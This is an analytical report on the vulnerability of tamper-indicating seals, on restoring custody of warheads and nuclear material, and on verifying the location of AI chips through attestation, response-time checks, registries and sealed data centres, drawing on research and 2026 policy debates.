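
### What Los Alamos tested

Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, studied 94 kinds of seal. They counted a seal as defeated only if its usual inspection procedure would not reveal the entry. The largest groups were adhesive tapes (28 kinds) and metal cables (18). Many seals proposed for warhead containers use optical fibres or electronics, but only five of the 94 did. They demonstrated one to three defeats for each seal, 132 in all. Every attack used tools and supplies that the public can buy and one person can carry.

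*Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) raised the number of defeats to 289. Its abstract describes 198 "additional" seals, but *Towards Better Tamper & Intrusion Detection* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2003) gives 198 as the total.

| | First study | Extended study |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of seal | 94 | 198 |
| Electrically powered kinds | 3 | 6 |
| Defeats demonstrated | 132 | 289 |
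| Mean time per defeat | 4.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| Median time | Not given | 1.4 minutes |
| Range of times | 3 seconds to 125 minutes | 3 seconds to 2 hours |
| Mean cost of tools and supplies | $56 | $126 |
| Median cost | Not given | $8 |
| Correlation between seal price and defeat time | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The medians are much lower than the means because a few attacks were slow or expensive. A typical defeat in the extended study took less than a minute and a half and cost $8, and repeating it on another seal of the same kind cost about ten cents.

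A seal's price barely predicted how long it took to defeat. In the first study, price accounted for less than 1% of the variation in defeat time, and each extra dollar added about a second. With 132 defeats, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.25, so a weak relationship is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

This result applies mainly to passive seals. The team later wrote that high-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than cheap mechanical ones, but by 2003 it had demonstrated attacks on only six powered designs.

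### How far the figures apply to warheads

The studies are strong evidence that each of these seals had at least one serious weakness, but they don't show how likely an attack is to get past a working inspector. Johnston and Garcia (2002), in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, explain that sponsors rarely pay for blind tests, in which inspectors don't know which seals have been attacked. Sponsors usually settle for a demonstration and a discussion of possible fixes.

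Even when inspectors take part in a test, the conditions are unrealistic. Managers tend to send their best people, who know that an attack is likely and look harder than usual. Seal owners have also often given the team attacking the seal a single sample and asked for it back undamaged, whereas a real attacker could practise on hundreds.

The times are for one well-practised person and exclude preparation. In the extended study, the team took a mean of 6.1 hours and a median of 36 minutes to devise an attack. That preparation might matter to a thief who has one chance at a parked lorry, but a warhead's host may have years, so even the longest attack in the study was quick for warhead custody.

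The results also depend on how closely the inspector looks. Johnston and Garcia sort defeats into four grades:

1. The attack passes the usual inspection.
2. It also passes an unusually careful look at the outside of the seal.
3. It passes even when the inspector opens the seal and examines the inside.
4. It passes examination with the best forensic techniques available.

They put about 15% of the 289 defeats in the fourth grade because they knew of no way to detect them. A more thorough examination might have revealed the other 85%, though not necessarily every time. The inspection procedure therefore matters a great deal, and a seal that fails under a quick roadside check might do much better if a laboratory took it apart.

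The sample did not closely resemble the seals a warhead treaty would use. Nearly all the seals were passive, and many were simple tapes, cables and plastic devices. The team did not publish how many were commercial designs and how many were government ones. About 16% of the 198 were in use for nuclear safeguards or under serious consideration for it. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2005), in *Nuclear safeguards and security*, reported that the team had by then defeated at least 20 seals in nuclear use somewhere in the world. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, noted that few seals seemed to have been designed for disarmament.

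A treaty could use better seals than most of those in the study, but as Johnston and colleagues point out, its inspectors would face a state with national laboratories rather than a few thieves or disloyal employees. The Los Alamos team used only low-tech methods because it never needed anything more advanced.

### Ten classes of attack

Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, counts at least 105 types of attack and groups most of them into ten classes. The table pairs each class with a safeguard from warhead custody that would make those attacks harder but not impossible.

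| Class | What the attacker compromises | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Picking | The closure, without damaging it | Adversarial testing before adopting the seal |
| Unsealing | The closure, with the damage hidden afterwards | Laboratory examination of used seals |
| Backdoor | The seal, before anyone fits it | Random choice among several seals |
| Seal data | Serial numbers, records or inspection reports | Signed records that both sides hold |
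| Seal reader | The device that verifies the seal | Equipment authentication |
| Electronic | The sensors, power, memory or signals of an electronic seal | Tamper-indicating housing |
| Replicating | The factory, to obtain a duplicate | Custody of the seals from manufacture onwards |
| Counterfeiting | The seal's identity, with a copy made elsewhere | A random pattern that is hard to copy |
| Failure mode | The way staff respond to errors and alarms | Rules agreed in advance |
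| Sabotage of sealing | The act of fitting the seal | Inspectors who work in pairs, with cameras |

Many of these attacks target the factory, the records, the device that reads the seal or the people involved, rather than the closed seal itself. A host is well placed to try them because it may supply the equipment and its staff may fit the seals, as they did at Jülich. Johnston and colleagues found that designers had given little thought to a dishonest installer.

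Tags fail in similar ways. The Los Alamos team showed that it could copy radio tags and contact memory buttons (small metal discs that store data), move them to another object, or fool the tag readers without copying the tags. These devices are good for stocktaking, where nobody is trying to deceive the reader, but Johnston and colleagues describe a "mission creep" in which managers come to treat them as security devices. The team raised a similar objection to tracking trucks with civilian GPS, because the signals are not authenticated and a receiver can accept false ones.

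### Security theater

In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, Johnston and Warner argue that seals in many security programmes, including nuclear ones, are largely "security theater", measures that look protective but would hardly slow a determined cheat. They blame poor designs, vague procedures and inspectors who have never practised spotting an attack. They expect future arms control treaties to have the same problem.

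Their evidence comes partly from the vulnerability studies and partly from a list of 25 warning signs, including pressure to deploy something quickly, promoters who badly want it to work, and a design that nobody with a hacker's mentality has examined. By their count, 16 of the signs often apply to nuclear seal programmes and another six are fairly common. They found that 17 often apply to information barriers, which measure a warhead but show inspectors only an unclassified result, and only six to the rule that two people must be present for sensitive work.

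The list is a useful set of questions but a weak measurement. Johnston and Warner did the scoring themselves and accept that others might score differently. Several signs, such as enthusiasm and a large investment, would fit almost any new technology, good or bad. Another sign is a conflict of interest, and Johnston's team had itself designed rival seals, the anti-evidence seals. The demonstrated defeats are stronger evidence, and these objections don't undermine them.

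Johnston and Warner think security theater can sometimes be useful. A weak inspection may get inspectors inside a plant, where they can talk to staff and notice things. It can also be a first step while negotiators work on something stronger. The danger is that governments mistake it for real security or come to prefer it because it is cheaper and less painful.

Defenders of seals can reply that no treaty would rely on a seal alone, since inspectors would also have cameras, portal monitors and records, and could take used seals home to examine. Johnston's own work provides much of the support for this reply. His team judged that 58% of its attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures and another 30% had workable ones. Johnston and Garcia believed that for many seals, staff who knew the likely attacks and watched for them would detect tampering far more often. Live monitoring would also help.

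Each part of this reply has a weakness:

- Without blind tests, nobody knows how much training improves detection.
- Laboratory examination may come too late, and it would have missed the 15% of defeats in the fourth grade.
- Johnston and Warner include video surveillance and real-time monitoring among the other measures at risk of becoming theater.
- They also warn that more layers do not always mean better security.

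So the two sides disagree less about whether seals can work than about whether governments will put in the effort. Past experience is not encouraging. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who are alarmed by a demonstration, relax when they hear there is an easy fix, and then never make it. The abstract of the 2002 study also describes simple improvements as "almost never implemented".

The IAEA now makes a vulnerability assessment part of authorising its equipment, according to its safeguards glossary. This removes one of the warning signs, at least on paper, although the glossary allows the agency to do the assessment without outside experts. When Sandia announced its Puck seal in 2024, it said the IAEA still worried that someone could bypass and repair the agency's devices, or counterfeit them, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre.

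No later public study appears to have repeated the Los Alamos work on a similar scale or tested the IAEA's newest seals in the same way. There are good reasons to keep the details of attacks secret, but Johnston and Garcia recommend publishing a summary that leaves those details out, so that outsiders can judge how thorough an assessment was. Until someone publishes such a summary for the current seals, readers should not treat the old defeat times as estimates for them or assume that newer seals are much better.

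### Five alarms from 500 honest seals

Seals can also look wrong when nobody has tampered with them. Johnston and colleagues estimate that about 2% of inspected seals are typically doubtful. Possible causes include tampering, manufacturing defects, wear and flat batteries.

Suppose a store has 500 sealed containers and each seal has a 1% chance of giving a false alarm at an inspection. The expected number of false alarms is

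$$500\times0.01=5$$

and if the seals fail independently, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx 99.3\%$$

An inspection with no alarms would be a little surprising. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per seal, inspectors should expect ten false alarms from 500 seals. To keep the chance of any false alarm in the store below 5%, the rate for each seal would have to be about one in 10,000.

Now suppose the host has opened one container, and a seal detects an opening 90% of the time. On average the inspectors will get 0.9 genuine alarms and almost exactly five false ones. Any particular alarm then has only about a 15% chance of being genuine:

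$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+499\times0.01}\approx 0.15$$

The total number of alarms would hardly help, because it would rise only from five to about six. In an honest store, about 3% of inspections would produce ten or more alarms. A count that high would justify a closer look at the seals or the staff, but it happens too often in honest stores to support an accusation.

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by accepting more wear and variation in seals, but they will miss more real openings. Johnston and Garcia think most users dislike the two errors about equally. Under a treaty, a false accusation could cause a diplomatic crisis, so an inspector may be tempted to pass a doubtful seal. Frequent false alarms add to this temptation because people stop taking alarms seriously, and a cheat can exploit that.

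Reading a doubtful seal again helps only if the first reading was wrong. If the seal is cracked, a second reading will show the same crack, and the inspectors will need a different kind of evidence, such as video of the container or an examination of its walls.

### When two layers are better than one

If a seal and a camera each miss 10% of intrusions, together they might miss

$$0.1\times0.1=0.01$$

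or 1%. This is true only if their failures are independent, meaning that the camera is no more likely to miss an intrusion that the seal has also missed. More generally,

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{seal misses})\times P(\text{camera misses}\mid\text{seal misses})$$

If the camera misses half of the intrusions that the seal misses, the combined miss rate is 5%. If it misses all of them, the rate is 10%, the same as with the seal alone. Even a correlation of only 0.11 between the two failures doubles the combined miss rate from 1% to 2%.

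In a warhead store, the failures of a seal and a camera could be connected in many ways. A power cut might stop the camera and an electronic seal together. The same tired inspector might check both, or the same host technician might maintain them. At Jülich, by the inspectors' account, the only camera with a view of the nuclear container went blank during the same episode in which the container had no seal. A host that intends to cheat will also look for a way past both, so their failures may be connected even if the equipment is completely separate. Johnston and Garcia call such combined weaknesses extraordinarily difficult to analyse.

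A second layer produces more false alarms too, unless inspectors ignore an alarm that only one layer gives. The next table assumes 500 containers, independent failures, and a 10% miss rate and 1% false-alarm rate for each layer:

| When inspectors act | Intrusions missed | Expected false alarms per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Only one layer, and it gives an alarm | 10% | 5 |
| Either of two layers gives an alarm | 1% | About 10 |
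| Both layers give an alarm | 19% | 0.05 |

If inspectors respond only when both layers raise an alarm, they would face almost no false alarms but miss more intrusions than with a single layer. A more sensible rule might be to investigate every alarm but make a formal accusation only when independent evidence supports it.

The IAEA normally uses two containment or surveillance measures where nuclear material is difficult to verify, to increase confidence and reduce the need to measure the material again. Warheads seem obvious candidates for this approach, since the host will probably resist repeated measurements.

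### How to restore custody

The IAEA does not treat a broken seal as proof that material has gone. Its practice suggests a procedure for a doubtful seal on a warhead container:

1. **Notify.** If the host broke the seal by accident or in an emergency, it tells the inspectors by the fastest means available. The IAEA expects the same, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.
2. **Freeze.** The container stays where it is, under a new seal or a camera, until the inspectors have finished.
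3. **Examine.** The inspectors check the seal, the way it was attached and the whole container. The IAEA requires all three checks before it accepts that a sealing system has worked. They keep the seal for laboratory examination.
4. **Compare records.** They look at video, door sensors, declared movements and the seals on neighbouring containers.
5. **Measure again.** They compare the warhead's radiation with the template from the first measurement.
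6. **Decide.** They accept the explanation, reject it, or apply the agreed rule for inconclusive cases.

The IAEA resolves an alarm by repeating the measurement, because its system rests on accounting for nuclear material, with seals and cameras in a supporting role. A new measurement of a warhead may confirm only its type, so inspectors have to rely more on the examination and the records.

Suppose a seal on a stored container gives the wrong pattern. The inspectors could reasonably accept that the seal was faulty if the camera worked throughout, nobody went near the container, its walls are undamaged, and the radiation reading matches the earlier one. But if the camera was off for 20 minutes, the radiation reading cannot rule out that someone swapped the warhead for another of the same type.

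How much this matters depends on the treaty. If the host has promised to dismantle 100 warheads of a type, dismantling a substitute of that type still counts as one fewer weapon. If the treaty limits the whole arsenal, inspectors also have to ask where the original went.

Both sides need to agree on the rules before the first alarm, as Johnston and colleagues recommend for any doubtful seal. The rules must cover who examines the seal, how long the inquiry may take, and what happens if it is inconclusive. Otherwise the host will have an interest in calling every alarm an accident, while the inspectors may suspect cheating. The Los Alamos proposal to deny the host credit for a doubtful warhead would settle individual cases without an accusation.

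Unresolved cases could accumulate, though. If 2% of 500 seals are doubtful at each inspection and the inquiry resolves nine out of ten, one warhead per inspection remains in doubt. With two inspections a year, 20 warheads would be in doubt after ten years. A treaty should probably limit the total number of unresolved cases as well as set a rule for each one, especially if the arsenals are small.

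The IAEA has rules of this kind. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), by the US think tank FDD, describes the agency's time limits for resolving anomalies and its goals for verifying material. Missing a goal is not in itself evidence of diversion. Staff first confirm the result, then look for the cause and ask the state to correct it. Where appropriate, they also assess how much the failure matters. If the state's explanations and routine inspections are not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection with wider access, after consulting the state.

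Such gaps used to be fairly common even in ordinary years. In 2000 there were 276 facilities with material that a state could use in weapons without further enrichment or irradiation in a reactor. The IAEA fully met its goal for verifying the quantity of this material at 88% of them and partly met it at another 7%. It fully met its goals for timely checks at 85%. According to FDD, the agency had stopped publishing such figures by its report for 2015, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how well the process works now.

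### When inspectors cannot go back

All of this depends on access, as the IAEA's experience in Iran shows. In February 2021 Iran interrupted monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal, which had covered the production of centrifuges as well as nuclear material. Two years later, the IAEA (2023) wanted an agreed set of measures that would "increase" its knowledge of how many centrifuges and parts Iran had made. Such a gap is hard to close because inspectors cannot count machines they do not know about. They would have the same problem with warheads that a state built or moved while monitoring was suspended.

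The interruption since June 2025 is more serious. After Israeli and US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, inspectors lost access to the affected facilities. A year later, the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the declared material there, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

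If inspectors return, they can weigh and measure whatever uranium they find. If it fully matched the last verified stockpile, the agency would regain much of what it knew. A shortfall would be harder to interpret, because the strikes may have buried or scattered some of the material and Iran may have moved some. The agency also does not know exactly where a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material.

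The UN nuclear agency has asked Iran to consider gradual technical steps towards resuming inspections. Iran replied that talks on inspections cannot resume while the United States threatens further attacks, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Since the June 2025 war, inspectors have visited only one Iranian site, the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September 2026.

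## Following AI chips after a first attestation

If inspectors lose track of a warhead, measuring it again may confirm only its type. Custody of an AI chip (a processor used to train and run AI models) should be easier to restore, because the most advanced chips can be identified individually. In an attestation, a chip uses a private key stored inside it to sign a statement about its identity or software. The verifier sends the chip a random number to sign, much as a reader does with an electronic seal, and checks the signature with the public key on record for that chip.

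A valid signature is good evidence that a particular chip responded at a particular moment. Afterwards, the owner might sell the chip, connect it to thousands of others to train a much larger model, or ship it to another country, where its signature would be just as valid.

A different customer might also start using the chip without it leaving its rack. This has already been a problem for US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China, because Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres abroad. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that since November 2026 overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China.

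Most recent proposals for tracking chips are meant to help enforce these controls against smuggling. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate committee he believed that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Most of the tools of warhead custody have a version for chips:

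| Warhead custody | Version for chips | What it can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | Serial number in a registry | Which chip the owner says it is | A copied or moved label |
| Fingerprint already in the object | Key inside the chip | Which chip is responding | Where it is and who is using it |
| Seal or enclosure | Sealed server, rack or room | Whether someone opened it | Changes made during an authorised repair |
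| Camera | Fixed cameras, or one that staff carry while an auditor directs them | Whether chips enter or leave | Forged video |
| Inspection | A visit to count chips and test a sample | What is there that day | Later movements |
| Taking a seal home to examine | Return of randomly chosen chips at short notice | Whether the owner can produce those chips quickly | What the chips were doing |
| Timing a light signal | Timing a signed response | The chip's greatest possible distance | Chips that are switched off |

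### Knowing where each chip should be

A chip's identity is useful only if someone has recorded where the chip should be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has licence applications and export filings. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records show cumulative past shipments, not what is in a data centre now. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from data centres in a special approval programme.

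Resale makes the records harder to follow. Nvidia sells some chips directly to customers and others through server makers or distributors, and the distributors usually supply smaller resellers around the world. Under US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips, unless they knew the reseller intended to divert them. They do have to ask questions if a sale looks suspicious.

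Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest a central registry of serial numbers and owners. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen reached a similar view in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They want one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, even if it changes hands several times.

Even a rough record can reveal a simple diversion. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. If that is right, an inspector could find the shortfall with only the import total and a count of the chips. A count would not reveal it if the owner had replaced the missing chips with lookalikes.

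### The replica servers

US prosecutors say this kind of substitution has already happened. In March 2026 they unsealed an indictment accusing three men linked to Super Micro, a US server maker, of conspiring to divert servers with advanced AI chips to China. Officers had arrested two of them and the third was a fugitive, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

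The indictment alleges that the group put non-working replicas of the servers in a company's warehouses in Southeast Asia to make it look as if the real servers were still there, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Before a Commerce Department check of the shipment due in December 2025, one of the defendants and another broker allegedly unpacked some replicas, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers and labels, and repacked the replicas in the manufacturer's boxes.

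There were allegedly thousands of replicas, and prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed the relabelling (Fortune, 2026). During the inspection, one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm (Avellar and Grunewald).

If the allegations are true, the inspection failed because the tag was a sticker that someone could move with heat. The video apparently did not reach the inspectors in time. A camera helps custody only if someone independent watches the recording before approving the shipment.

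Avellar and Grunewald recommend using serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirming a chip's identity with an attestation from the chip while it is powered on. In the warehouse, inspectors could have picked ten boxed servers at random, had them plugged in and sent each chip a random number to sign. A non-working replica could not have signed it, and a working server with cheaper chips would not have had the right keys. If half the servers had been replicas, a random sample of ten would have included none of them about once in 1,000 inspections.

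The inspectors would need to bring their own computer and connect it directly to the server. Otherwise the owner could forward the random number to the real chip in China and send back its signature, although the extra delay might reveal the trick. Even a successful test would not show that the chips stayed in the warehouse after the inspectors left.

Testing also takes longer than reading a label, because staff have to unpack each server and find enough power for it. Inspectors would probably test only a sample. For the rest of the visit, Avellar and Grunewald suggest the easier steps of checking the identity of company representatives against a list sent in advance and examining the stickers for signs of tampering.

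### Asking for a chip back

Inspectors could avoid the journey by asking the owner to send in a few chips. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random from the registry. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff there check each chip and return it. If a chip is late, missing or altered, BIS investigates or sends inspectors.

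Sending chips to BIS should not disrupt a data centre much, because chips already fail and need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. BIS could also lend the owner a replacement while it has the original. But the study covered A100 and H100 chips, and the owner of a newer system with several processors on one board might have to send the whole board.

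A smuggler could meet the deadline for one chip by flying it from southern China to Singapore in a few hours and posting it from there. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring an established courier such as FedEx or DHL, to make it harder to send the chip from an unauthorised place, but this would not stop someone from carrying the chip across the border first. Bringing back 50 chips at two days' notice would be much harder when they are in use in other people's servers, so the number of chips requested matters as much as the deadline.

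Embassy staff would also need secure storage and training to spot replicas and swapped labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate random returns, like visits, as highly effective. CSET, however, considers mail-in inspections less robust than location checks based on response time.

### Location by response delay

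GPS is a poor way to locate a chip in a data centre. Its signals often can't get through the walls, and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The main alternative is to measure how long the chip takes to respond to a message, or ping:

1. The registry gives the chip's declared location, for example a data centre in Malaysia.
2. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place nearby, sends the chip a random number.
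3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records the time the exchange took.
5. Other landmarks do the same. The chip must be within the distance that each of them has calculated.

The calculation is the same as for a camera feed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can be no further away than

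$$d\le\frac{200{,}000\ \text{km/s}\times 0.005\ \text{s}}{2}=500\ \text{km}$$

At the full speed of light, which is the safer assumption, the limit is 750 km.

Whether this is precise enough depends on the place. Johor, in southern Malaysia, is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province. If a landmark in Johor receives a chip's signed response within 5 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in China. But Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a chip that responded as quickly to a landmark there could still be in China.

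The chip also has to sign quickly, because every millisecond it spends on the signature adds up to 100 km to the calculated distance. Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to need a firmware update to give chips a secure, automated way to respond to landmarks. CSET puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that distance corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond.

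This method does not need much new equipment. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne estimated that a software system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same work, estimate under $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for a network of landmarks. If the network covered a million chips, the top of that range would be $12.50 per chip a year. These estimates do not include the inspectors who would have to investigate suspicious responses. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

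### When a chip cannot respond

During shipping and storage, a chip has no power or network connection, so it cannot respond. Avellar and Grunewald write that a diversion in this period would be undetectable. A registry could help a little, because a chip that left the factory in March and had not responded by September would be overdue. But new data centres often open late, so a smuggler could blame a construction delay.

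The methods used for warheads in transit might cover part of this gap. Exporters could seal the crates, and the receiver could check the seals and get an attestation from each chip on arrival. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) describes a Reuters report that US authorities have hidden trackers in some server shipments they thought smugglers might divert. But a tracker follows the server or its packaging, so a thief who finds it can leave it behind.

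Once the chip is running, the owner can delay its response to the verifier by sending it over a longer route. This cannot make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia, but it can make the result inconclusive. A fast private line can make a chip appear closer than it is, but only if the verifier estimates distance from normal internet delays instead of the speed of light.

Two other weaknesses are more serious. Someone who controls a landmark can report false times. Also, anyone who extracts a chip's private key can put it in another computer near the landmark and have that computer respond in the chip's place. The response times would be genuine, but they would reflect that computer's location instead of the chip's. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more landmarks near places with a high risk of smuggling and a registry of intended locations, but neither would stop someone from using an extracted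 key.

Some owners may not want to disclose a location. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a system in which neighbouring machines keep checking that the others are still there. Owners might accept this more easily, because the verifier learns that the machines are together but not where they are. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together, so the system would be weak against an owner prepared to do that. It would also need updating whenever staff replaced a machine.

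### What industry objects to

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed a bill to require chip tracking, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

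Nvidia's own product now makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI chips to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses data from servers and response delays to assess where chips are, and already covers more than 100,000 of them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*). Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start.

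An opinion article in Tech Policy Press argued that tracking would not work at scale and, more persuasively, that a chip's location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be serving a US company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its response time would be the same in both cases. The article is right about context, even if it was too pessimistic about the technology.

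Nvidia has also said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, from a group campaigning for the bill, says the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that might hinder a chip's operation. That answers the worry about a government switching chips off. Owners may still worry that any new channel into a chip gives hackers another way in, and that risk depends on how well the manufacturer builds the channel.

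CSET falls between the two camps. It concluded that tracking would help enforcement by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. It favours a central system based on pings, with physical inspections to follow up leads and a certified third party running the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Under Nvidia's requirement, the company that sells the chips also provides the tool for checking on its customers. Warhead inspectors would object to a similar arrangement, though Nvidia may be more worried about penalties than a host state would be.

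### The Chip Security Act

The bill in dispute is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Secretary could choose among several mechanisms, including on-site audits, company statements and pings. Newsroom America calls the company statements "attestations", but no chip signs them.

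With this flexibility, the law could produce strong or very weak custody. A company's statement about its own stock is much like a host's ledger. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound, because an owner who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or bring in replicas. CSET nevertheless recommends starting with a choice of methods, so that companies can test them before BIS decides whether to impose one.

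By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it and two other export-control measures. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet released the final text. A few days later, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures without delay, according to *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026).

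### Sealed data centres under a treaty

An international agreement to limit AI training would be harder to verify, because the state hosting the chips might be able to extract their keys. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think location checks on the chips themselves probably need better protection against tampering before they can be used. Physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors from other countries would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure the chips stayed there.

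Scher and Thiergart would follow chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and developers may learn to train one model across many small sites. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is easier to watch. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, also include a global registry and chain of custody for chips in their proposal for pausing dangerous AI training. They do not assume governments are ready to agree to it.

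Existing chips are a problem for both proposals. A register that starts at the factory will not include them, so governments would have to declare their stocks and let inspectors check them. Chain of custody cannot reveal undeclared chips, just as it cannot reveal undeclared warheads.

In a declared data centre, inspectors could seal a server, a rack or the whole room. They would first get an attestation from every chip inside and record its position. After sealing the enclosure, they could use cameras and repeated attestations to check that the same chips were still there. Unlike a warhead container, the enclosure needs openings for electricity, cooling and data, and inspectors would have to examine each one.

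The data cables are especially important because they determine which chips can work together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the flow of data between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips might have fast connections to each other but only a very slow one to the outside. That connection could carry a model's written answers but would be too slow for the groups to train a large model together. Seals would help show that nobody had added another cable.

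They also describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks what the chip is doing, inside an enclosure that might destroy the chip if it detects tampering. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, and then fit it to existing chips. Such an enclosure is closer to a weapon's self-protection than to a seal, because it stops the intruder instead of leaving evidence. False alarms would also be expensive. If one enclosure in 1,000 misfired each year, a site with 100,000 separately protected chips would lose 100 a year.

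### What repairs do to seals

A warhead container can stay closed for years, but staff often have to open servers. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or nearly nine a week, and each replacement would break a seal.

Smaller enclosures would not reduce the number of broken seals, but they would expose fewer chips each time. If chips fail independently, the chance that an enclosure of $n$ chips needs opening within a year is $1-0.9955^n$:

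| Chips in each enclosure | Chance of at least one replacement in a year | Chips exposed across the site in a year, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.5% | 3,600 |
| 72 | 28% | 32,400 |
| 128 | 44% | 57,600 |

The true numbers are probably higher, because staff also open servers to repair fans, power supplies and cables. The rate is uncertain, since 0.45% of 1,056 chips is fewer than five a year. But unless the rate is far too high, inspectors at a large site would deal with broken seals every week. They would need a routine for authorised openings, perhaps filming the work and requiring a new seal and attestation afterwards.

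A faulty chip may not be able to sign anything, so a host could declare a working chip broken, remove it and use it elsewhere. The host could also hand over a replica or a different broken chip in its place. Inspectors would have to examine the removed chip, and either keep it or watch staff destroy it. A similar rule has warhead inspectors keep used seals. A host should find this easier to accept if the chip has no data left on it.

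After a repair or a camera failure, new attestations can show that every working chip is back in its place, but not what the chips did in the meantime. Warhead inspectors have no equally good way to recover from such a gap.

Inspectors can at least estimate how much work the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre shows that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation. Suppose inspectors lose track of 10,000 chips for a day, and each can do about $4\times10^{14}$ useful calculations a second, which is roughly what an H100 might manage in training. The most they could have done is

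$$10{,}000\times86{,}400\ \text{s}\times4\times10^{14}\ \text{per second}\approx3.5\times10^{23}$$

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention $10^{25}$ calculations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run. One day would be about 3.5% of that, so the host would need about 29 such days to reach it. The days would not have to be consecutive, because a developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so inspectors would have to add up all the gaps across every site that could have contributed to the same model.

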